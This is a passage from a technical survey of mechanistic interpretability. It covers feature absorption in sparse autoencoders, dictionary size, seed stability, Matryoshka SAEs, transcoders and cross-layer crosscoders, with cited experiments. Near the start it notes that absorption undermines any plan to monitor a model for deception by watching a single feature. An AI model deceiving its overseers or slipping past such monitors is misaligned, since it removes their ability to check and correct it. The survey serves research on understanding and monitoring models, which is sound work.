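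The main "starts with S" feature was not active on "short", although the probe correctly classified the first letter and the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Switching it off lowered the logit for S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6. Switching off any other feature changed this difference by less than 0.5. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared.

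Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider or sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a word only if the general features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly replaces them. The count also stops at layer 17 of 26, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token.

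They did not regard all splitting as a problem. In another SAE, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and one for lower-case l, which a researcher can easily find and use as a pair. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature's strongest examples look correct and don't show which words are missing.

A feature's failure to activate is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. Chanin and colleagues pointed out that this matters for anyone who hopes to monitor a model for deception by watching one feature. The missing activation can also make a circuit misleading. For most words that start with S, the circuit might run from the word through "starts with S" to the answer. For "short", it would run straight from the word's own feature to the answer, as if the model had memorised that case. A researcher could conclude that the model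 has two mechanisms when it has only one.

### Whether any dictionary size is the right one

If there were a fixed set of true features, larger dictionaries should get closer to it. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller features).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests for completeness by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, a method it calls stitching. Most of the SAEs were trained on GPT-2 small's activations and had between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduced the reconstruction error if the feature carried information the smaller SAE lacked. The error rose if the smaller SAE already had that information, because the reconstruction then included it twice. Features usually lowered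 the error if their decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE.

In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 mostly represented the same information as features in the smaller SAE, and swapping them in for those features reduced both the error and the number of active features on average. Some of the replacements resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both a "blue" feature and a "square" feature.

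To test whether SAE features can be broken into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each vector. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

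The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the Einstein feature may well contain something that its listed parts don't. The meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, and there is no reason to think its own features are indivisible. The experiment makes it hard to treat SAE features as indivisible, but it doesn't identify better units, as Leask and colleagues acknowledged. They studied only two language models and no dictionary near the size of Anthropic's largest.

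Circuit explanations therefore depend on the size of the dictionary. When a model is asked where Einstein was born, a small dictionary might show features for "scientist" and "German" leading to "Germany", which looks like an inference from general attributes. A large one might show a single "Einstein" feature leading to the same answer, which looks like recall of a fact. The model's computation is the same in both cases. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

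### Agreement between training runs

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

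Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of words. A single training run can therefore miss a meaningful feature by chance.

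Agreement across seeds was lower for larger dictionaries, and lower for TopK SAEs than for older ReLU SAEs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93.3% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary with only 15 features. Longer training also helped in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where the share of classified features that were stable across seeds rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion. But more data can't fully solve the problem, since the features in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs still differed across seeds after training on 8 billion tokens.

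The features that differ between runs may also matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, about 75% of the features from one run had a close match in another. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation rather than meaning. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable features.

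Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same subspace, although they rarely matched one by one. This suggests that the features from each run captured similar information but divided it up differently. The 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model with smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder vectors.

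Whether two features count as the same can depend on whether we compare their decoder vectors or their activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two features can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, or have decoder vectors at right angles and always be active together. For example, suppose feature splitting divides a general feature into four equally active parts that are never active at the same time and all keep its decoder vector. Each part then has a decoder similarity of 1 with the original, but an activation similarity of only √(1/4), or 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, each part would match the original by decoder similarity but not by activation similarity.

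None of these experiments compared whole circuits. If unstable features have little effect on average, the main steps of a circuit should usually reappear in another run. But each circuit explains a single prompt, and a rare feature can be decisive for that prompt even if its average effect over ordinary text is small.

### Dictionaries with several levels

One response is to make the dictionary learn general and specific features together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. Their main version had 65,536 features. It had to rebuild each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, then 14,336, then 30,720, and finally all of them. The training loss adds up the five errors:

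Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features.

An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows why this helps. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which activated on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", because a separate Lily feature had absorbed it. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general feature can be in the smallest dictionary and the Lily feature in a larger one. The smallest dictionary must then reconstruct "Lily" without the Lily feature, so the loss would rise if the general feature did not activate there.

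Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with several other kinds, including BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across each batch of tokens. The results below are for SAEs with an average of 40 active features per token. The absorption rate is the share of words whose first letter the probe identified but whose letter features did not activate because another feature activated in their place.

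| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. Reconstruction was slightly worse, but the model's predictions were about as good as with BatchTopK when more features were active. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that splitting and absorption come from the training objective and are not a fundamental limit of SAEs.

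The improvement in absorption is large, but it was measured on a spelling test. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents a newer hierarchical dictionary, also uses first letters to measure splitting and absorption. The gains may not be as large for concepts such as harm or deception, which have no agreed list of the cases a general feature should cover. Nesting also doesn't prevent absorption when both the general and the specific feature are in the smallest dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs.

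Another response is that researchers don't need a single correct level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues argue that interpretable concepts exist at several levels of abstraction and that researchers need different ones at different times. Bricken and colleagues had already worked this way with base64, using a small dictionary to find the category and a larger one to study its subtypes. This answers the finding that SAEs have no canonical units well, provided that researchers report which dictionary they used. It does not justify absorption, because a feature for words starting with S that leaves out "short" is misleading at any level.

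### What transcoders inherit

Because transcoders keep the same kind of sparsity penalty as SAEs, nothing in their design removes splitting or absorption. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used for cross-layer transcoders is

λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · fᵢ)

where c is a constant and dᵢ joins together all the decoder vectors of feature i. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about λ however strong it is. Two strong general features therefore cost about 2λ, and one narrow feature that replaces them costs about λ. The saving is close to half, compared with 29% under the standard SAE penalty in the blue-square example.

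Splitting occurs in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. They also often had to group related features by hand into supernodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two features in a public Gemma Scope dictionary that track the same neuron with slightly shifted responses, though such cases were rare among the features that matched neurons.

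The features a transcoder learns also depend on the random seed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared transcoders with a method that decomposes a model's weights directly, and found that transcoder features were about as similar across seeds as the parts found by that method, or slightly less similar. The paper treats consistency across seeds as desirable but less important than mechanistic faithfulness, because a method could find the same features on every run without matching the steps the model takes.

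Ameisen and colleagues noticed that features became less general as their transcoders grew, but warned that a smaller transcoder captures less of the model's computation.

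## Linking features through an MLP layer with transcoders

Even if a dictionary had no gaps and its features were at the right level of detail, researchers would still need to find out how each feature affects later ones. MLP layers are the main obstacle, because a feature's effect through an MLP layer depends on what else is active.

### Why SAE features have no fixed link

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1.5), where A and B are the activations of two features. When A and B both equal 1, the output is 0.5. Removing either feature lowers the neuron's input to −0.5 and its output to zero, so each feature seems to deserve credit for the whole 0.5. The two credits add up to 1.0, twice the output. Researchers can also calculate credit by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that feature. The slope is 1 while the neuron is on, so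 A and B each get a credit of 1, for a total of 2.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and both results change with the input. If B were 0.4, the neuron would be off with or without A. If B were 2, removing A would lower the output from 1.5 to 0.5. Removing A therefore lowers the output by 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on B.

An SAE feature before an MLP layer affects one after it through all of the layer's neurons, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer. If the neurons are ReLUs, the slope from an earlier feature i to a later, active feature j is

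Σₙ (eⱼ · uₙ) gₙ (wₙ · dᵢ)

where wₙ and uₙ are the input and output weights of neuron n, and gₙ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Everything in the sum is fixed except gₙ, which depends on all the other features that feed the neuron. A different input switches different neurons on and gives a different slope.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, gives an example of why this matters. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a feature after the MLP layer. A researcher doesn't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would fail to activate it in another sentence. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general answer but no longer shows how much the link matters on any one of them.

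### Circuits built from SAE features

Marks and colleagues instead measured links on chosen inputs. The nodes in their Pythia-70M circuits are features and error terms. They used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how much more likely the model made "are" than "is". A node's importance was how much this difference changed when they replaced the node's value with its value on the other input.

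Testing every node separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects with gradients. Attribution patching, the estimate that needs the least compute, multiplies the change in a node's value by the gradient. It takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the nodes together, but it is inaccurate if the gradient changes between the node's old and new values. In the example with A and B, it predicts that removing A lowers the output by 1, but the true decrease is 0.5.

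Marks and colleagues mostly used a slower method based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the two values. As A falls from 1 to 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average over the whole path is 0.5, which gives the correct effect. In practice, attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues used similar approximations to estimate the strength of links between nodes.

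The method produced circuits that people could read. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". A circuit of 86 nodes showed two routes to the correct verb. In one, features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of "that the managers like" helped carry this information to the end of the clause. The circuit was small enough to label by hand, but it accounted for only 21% of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

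SAE circuits were also useful in practice. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses', using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They found a circuit with 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and further training raised it to 89.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9%.

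Because the circuits include the error terms, these experiments study the original model. But the strength of each link still comes from a particular set of inputs, so the circuit doesn't give a general rule for how one feature affects another.

The larger size of neuron circuits was also weaker evidence for SAEs than it seemed. Marks and colleagues had treated the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the verb test on Llama 3.1 8B using the units between the layer's two matrices, which are what "neurons" usually means. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also switched to an attribution method that replaces each nonlinear function with multiplication by a number, fixed at its value for the given input. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly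 perfect results, and the circuits were as small and accurate as those built from SAE features.

Learned features are therefore not always necessary for a small circuit. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, since they are part of the model. But a small circuit can still be hard to read if its neurons respond to several unrelated things. The links are also no more general than those in an SAE circuit, because the multipliers change with the input.

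### How a transcoder replaces the layer

A transcoder computes its features fᵢ(x) in the same way as an SAE, but x is now the MLP layer's input. Its prediction of the layer's output is

TC(x) = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

and Dunefsky and his co-workers trained it to minimize

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The transcoder has to learn which inputs lead to which outputs because, unlike an SAE trained on the same output, it does not take MLP(x) as input. It is a wide MLP layer trained with a penalty that keeps most of its units off.

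The links between transcoder features follow from the structure of the residual stream. Consider a feature t in a later layer. Before the ReLU, its value, called the pre-activation, is

hₜ = eₜ · x + bₜ

where x is now the residual vector at that later layer. This vector is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. If a transcoder stands in for each earlier MLP layer, the layer's contribution to x is a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. An earlier feature s at the same token therefore contributes

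fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

to the pre-activation of t. The activation fₛ depends on the input, but the dot product dₛ · eₜ comes only from the transcoders' weights. If the dot product is 0.6 and feature s has an activation of 5, it contributes 3. If its activation is 2 on another input, it contributes 1.2. Adding the contributions of all earlier features to those of the biases, the embedding and the attention heads gives the pre-activation exactly, as long as the model runs on the transcoders' outputs or the sum also includes their errors.

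A feature can also affect a later token through an attention head. Its decoder vector passes through the head's fixed linear map, and the result is multiplied by the attention weight from the later token to the earlier one. That weight depends nonlinearly on the input, as does the normalization that rescales the residual vector before it enters a layer. Ameisen and colleagues hold both at their values on the prompt under study, which keeps the sums linear but doesn't explain why the head attends where it does.

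### What the transcoder does and doesn't simplify

Transcoders don't remove the nonlinearity. Suppose a transcoder feature takes A and B as inputs, each with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1.5. When A and B are both 1, its pre-activation is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The contributions from A, B and the bias now add up to the pre-activation. But removing either A or B still turns the feature off, so each gets credit for the full 0.5, and the credits still add up to twice the feature's activation.

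A transcoder moves the nonlinear step into features that a researcher can often interpret. A and B now influence a small number of active features, each with a threshold, instead of thousands of neurons. If one of these features responds to years in citations, for example, a researcher can see that it activates only when there is both a year and an earlier opening parenthesis, and can then look at what it affects.

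Ge, Zhu and colleagues developed transcoders in parallel with Dunefsky's group and posted their paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, a month earlier, in May 2024. They made the same argument, pointing out that if one feature strongly activates another on one input, it should usually do so on other inputs too, unless features with negative links are also active.

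A simple example comes from GPT-2 small, where one feature is active on text inside square brackets. Its main source of activation was a feature for the opening bracket, mostly through a single attention head. In a string with nested brackets, the opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1% of the activation at one position and 314.2% at another, after an inner bracket had closed. Contributions can exceed 100% because others can be negative, and the largest negative one here came from a feature for the closing bracket.

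### First tests on language models

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They trained SAEs on the outputs of an MLP layer and transcoders on its inputs and outputs, then measured how much the model's loss rose when it used each one's output. At a given number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to grow in larger models. The comparison may favour transcoders, because the researchers lacked the computing power to tune the learning rate separately for SAEs and used the one they had chosen for transcoders.

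They also tried to interpret 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which was which. Both the transcoder and the SAE took the MLP layer's input, so their features responded to the same kind of activation. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. That difference means little with samples this small, so the result suggests that transcoders are about as interpretable as SAEs.

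The fixed part of each link lets a researcher learn about a feature before seeing any text that activates it. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

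Dunefsky and colleagues used this to work out what features respond to without reading the text that activates them. In one case they chose a random feature from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, found an input that activated it strongly, and traced contributions back through earlier transcoders and attention heads. Features for semicolons contributed from the current token, a feature for years from the token before, and features for surnames and an opening parenthesis from further back. They guessed that the chosen feature responds to semicolons between citations. They then looked at the examples that activated it most, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

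The researchers needed both parts of the links to make their guess. They used the activations to see which features mattered on this input and the weights to work out what those features meant. The test was strict because they committed to an explanation before they could check it, but they tried only a few such cases, all from one layer.

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a year later than 37. Other researchers had found that the MLP in layer 10 was important for this. Dunefsky and colleagues compared keeping only the transcoder features whose activity varied most across 100 such prompts with keeping only the neurons that varied most. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder performed better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Some features activated on years in a certain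 range and promoted the years that followed.

Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance. This feature raised the scores of all years about equally, so it didn't help the model choose a later one. Even without it, the transcoder never fully matched the original model. It gave a short, plausible explanation of the layer but left out part of what the layer does.

### Adding a direct path

In January 2025, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, ran a larger comparison using newer TopK training. They also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from the layer's input straight to its output:

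TC(x) = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + Wx

The matrix W handles the part of the MLP layer that is close to linear. A transcoder with 32 active features responds to small changes in at most 32 directions of its input, while an MLP layer may respond to hundreds. The skip path adds the missing directions without activating more features.

The table gives some of their results. Detection accuracy measures how well a language model's description of each feature separated text that activated the feature from text that did not. Half of the examples activated the feature, so guessing would score 50%.

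| Model and active features per token | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M, 32 | Loss increase | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | Detection accuracy | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | Loss increase | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Detection accuracy | 75.8% | not tested | 79.6% |
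| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Loss increase | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

Both kinds of transcoder had more interpretable features than SAEs, but plain transcoders damaged the model's predictions more. The transcoder's loss increase should have fallen when it could use 64 features instead of 32, but it didn't, so small differences in the table may be noise. Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures in every model the researchers tested, including Pythia-410M and Llama 3.2 1B. For these reasons, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used skip transcoders for its main experiments.

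Better features and lower error don't guarantee better circuits. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to improve circuit analysis, but they ran no circuit experiments and left interpreting the skip path to future work. Because the skip path is linear, it keeps links between features fixed, but an effect that passes through it has no readable feature along the way. Feature absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs, although the measurements were noisy.

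*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a model whose features researchers already know. Each MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, so an SAE could represent it perfectly. The SAE also has the easier task because it receives the output it must reconstruct. Transcoders still recovered the layer's known features better on every measure, across two levels of sparsity and several training methods. Receiving the layer's input seems to help a transcoder find the units that produced the output. However, the model's MLP layers are sparse by design, and nobody knows how closely ordinary MLP layers resemble them.

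### Whether the transcoder computes the same thing

A transcoder learns to match an MLP layer's outputs, but different calculations can give the same outputs. Its features are meant to explain how the layer works, yet they can be readable and reproduce the outputs accurately while being wrong about how the layer computes them. This problem is more serious for transcoders than for SAEs, because an SAE only has to describe an activation, and a readable, accurate description is useful even if others are possible.

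Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen. His example replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU units can do this for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. This time the transcoder learned an extra feature that detected the repeated example and produced all three 1s. The sparsity penalty favours this feature because it handles the example alone, while the correct method needs three active features.

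The extra feature creates false links. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated example it gives 1, 1 and 1, which is correct. If x₂ falls to 0.5, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, while the correct answer is 1, 0.5 and 1. A circuit based on this feature would show the second number affecting the first and third outputs, although the original calculation treats each number separately.

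Real transcoders have less freedom than this example may suggest. Each one has to match its layer's output after a single nonlinear step, so a later layer can't mask an error in an earlier one. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms, which would probably have to be the same if their memory matched after every step. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that varied training data will help, but they accept that even zero error on that data wouldn't guarantee that a transcoder computes the same function as its layer. They therefore check their circuits by changing features in the original model.

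Olah tested a more direct remedy, training the transcoder to match the MLP layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This training removed the memorized feature, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds many small slopes that have no useful meaning.

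In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how well the slopes of existing transcoders match those of the MLP layers. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely copied individual neurons, which alone also scored about 0.3, while the other features together scored about 0.05.

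Across 13 public transcoders, such neuron copies made up a small part of most dictionaries but were active far more often than other features. In many late layers, they accounted for about half of all feature activity. They were also more stable, as most of the features shared by pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed were neuron copies. Even a transcoder with a million features shared only 22,000 with its partner, close to the 20,480 units in the original layer, counting positive and negative activity separately.

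The low Jacobian score doesn't directly measure how many links are wrong. A transcoder with few active features can't reproduce every slope, and some of the missing slopes may be the unimportant ones that Olah describes. The test also covers only small changes to the input. Still, the low score weakens the claim that transcoders reveal how an MLP layer works in a way that single neurons can't.

The researchers also kept only the most active neurons and trained one linear map to correct their combined output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, even though it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns may therefore improve its reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

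Transcoders still separate some concepts that neurons mix. The researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. In the text that most activated the best transcoder feature for a phrase, the feature was active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things were active in one layer. The transcoder had features specific to red, each of which combined two to four neurons. The researchers regard this as early evidence that transcoders can separate concepts that neurons mix, but they are unsure how much the original model uses such features.

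## Linking features across many layers with cross-layer transcoders

Transcoders give features a fixed link through a single MLP layer, but most computations pass through many layers. Training a separate dictionary for each layer can make a circuit look much more complicated than the computation it represents. This can happen when one concept stays in the residual stream for many layers, or when several layers compute one feature together.

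### Repeated features and shared features

Lindsey and colleagues showed in their 2024 note on crosscoders how a concept that stays in the residual stream can complicate a circuit. In their example, two features are present in five consecutive layers. The MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into a new feature, which then stays in the stream. Training a separate SAE on each layer would give 13 features (5 + 5 + 3). Ten of the links between them would only connect a feature to itself one layer later, and four would show how the model forms the new feature. If each concept had a single feature, three features and two links would be enough.

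Real models do repeat features in this way. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared SAEs in neighbouring layers and found that many features pass through from the layer before. Some others are approximate logical combinations of earlier features.

Transcoders avoid part of this repetition because they reproduce only what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. A concept that stays in the stream unchanged needs no new feature, since a dot product can link two features across any number of layers. But an MLP layer can strengthen a concept that is already there, and each layer that does so needs its own feature for that concept.

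Cross-layer superposition is a different problem, in which a model splits one step of a computation between layers. Two neighbouring MLP layers read nearly the same vector, and later layers read the sum of their outputs, so the two can work almost in parallel on the same step. Lindsey and colleagues thought this would be quite natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps.

It is hard to tell from activations alone whether two layers computed a feature jointly or the later layer amplified a feature that already existed. Suppose layer 1 adds a concept to the residual stream with strength 2, and layer 2 adds the same concept with strength 1. If layer 2 worked from the same information as layer 1, the two layers computed the feature jointly. If layer 2 responded to what layer 1 had written, it amplified the existing feature. The stream looks the same in both cases. The survey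 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also treats persistence and joint formation as separate questions. It found no published limit on how many features a model could store by spreading them over layers.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several layers. Each feature has one activation per token, but a separate encoder vector eᵢᵐ and decoder vector dᵢᵐ for every layer m:

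fᵢ = ReLU(Σₘ eᵢᵐ · xᵐ + bᵢ)

x̂ᵐ = bᵐ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᵐ

Here xᵐ is the model's activation at layer m and x̂ᵐ is the rebuilt version. The training loss adds up the errors in all layers and charges each feature for the total length of its decoder vectors:

Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖

An earlier method used one dictionary for all of a model's layers but required each feature to have the same direction in every layer. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction changes.

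Crosscoders come in three main forms, which differ in what a feature can read and what it has to predict.

| Form | Each feature reads from | Each feature helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

An acausal crosscoder is a poor basis for a circuit because one of its features may depend on layer 12 and help reconstruct layer 3, although layer 12 cannot affect layer 3 at the same token. Causal crosscoders respect the order of the layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes them as a generalization of transcoders. The strictly causal form in the table is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

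A CLT replaces only MLP layers. Lindsey and colleagues considered several ways to add attention, including an interpretable replacement for the attention layers, before the team settled on holding attention patterns fixed.

### The 18-layer experiment

To find out how much structure layers share, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. They compared it with a separate SAE for each layer, varying the number of features and the length of training for both. At the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. It could represent a concept repeated across layers once and use the remaining features for other concepts.

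Each crosscoder feature has weights for all 18 layers, so training it takes about as much compute as training 18 SAE features. If the layers had no features in common, a crosscoder would need as many features as all the SAEs combined, and about 18 times as much compute. In the experiment, it needed only about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss at large budgets, which suggests that the layers share many features.

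The crosscoder's advantage was clearer when the researchers counted each active feature once for the whole model. The SAEs' count included every repetition of a concept, so the crosscoder gave a much shorter description at the same error. Researchers could try to merge similar SAE features after training, but differences between training runs make the features hard to match.

Versions that used less compute achieved only part of the gain. When the researchers limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss fell fairly steadily as the window widened, so no small window captured most of the benefit. A weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many features as the acausal one to match its performance, though the weakly causal version used compute slightly more efficiently.

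Most features had their longest decoder vector in one layer, with shorter ones before and after it. The lengths often fell gradually, and many features had substantial decoder vectors in most or all layers. The directions of these vectors were much more similar across layers than expected by chance. They still drifted a lot, even between layers where the feature was strong, whereas a feature that the residual stream merely carried forward would keep its direction.

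A separate experiment on a single MLP layer suggested a reason for the drift. Its crosscoder read the residual stream just before the layer and reconstructed both that stream and the layer's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those found only before the layer, only in its output, or in both. For features found in both, the directions in the two places tended to be weakly similar, though the similarity varied widely. MLP layers seem to pass on many features largely unchanged but along a new direction.

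Many of the features found only in the output were more abstract than their inputs. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while its strongest inputs each responded to one such word in particular contexts.

The experiment gives good evidence that layers share structure, but weaker evidence for cross-layer superposition. As Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged, a feature that grows gradually could come from several layers working together, or from one layer that creates it and others that amplify it.

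### How many layers a crosscoder feature depends on

Long decoder vectors in many layers show where a feature helps with reconstruction, but not which layers determine whether it is active. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured each layer's effect on feature activation directly, using crosscoders trained on eight positions in the middle of each of several models. They set each layer's activations to zero in turn at the crosscoder's input and recorded the relative change in each feature's activation. A feature's functional coherence is the sum of these changes divided by the largest one.

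Suppose that hiding one layer changes a feature's activation by 80%, hiding either of two others changes it by 40%, and hiding any of the remaining five has no effect. The feature's functional coherence is then (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 2. A feature that depended equally on all eight layers would score 8.

In Pythia-410M, the ratio averaged about 2 for a standard crosscoder. Calculated from decoder lengths, it was above 7, so the features seemed to span nearly all the layers although only one or two layers mattered much to their activation. The training loss allows this because it scores each layer's reconstruction separately and has no term that rewards a feature for using several layers.

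Demou and colleagues built every feature's weights in a cross-layer transcoder from a shared set of patterns across layers, and they hid each layer's input at random 5% of the time during training. Together, these changes roughly doubled average functional coherence, but neither worked alone. Features with high coherence scores tended to respond to concepts, such as US states and cities, while features with low scores responded to digits or closing brackets. In dictionaries of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B, a language model acting as judge found 3,319 features with a shared meaning in the new version and 405 in the standard one.

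Some of the improvement had little to do with using more layers. Demou and colleagues also tested how well single features could classify texts in six tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 score was 51% for the standard crosscoder, 65% for SAEs, 73% with both changes, and 82% with shared patterns alone. But shared patterns alone did not raise functional coherence. These results come from one training run per model and version, and nobody has tested the method over a model's full depth.

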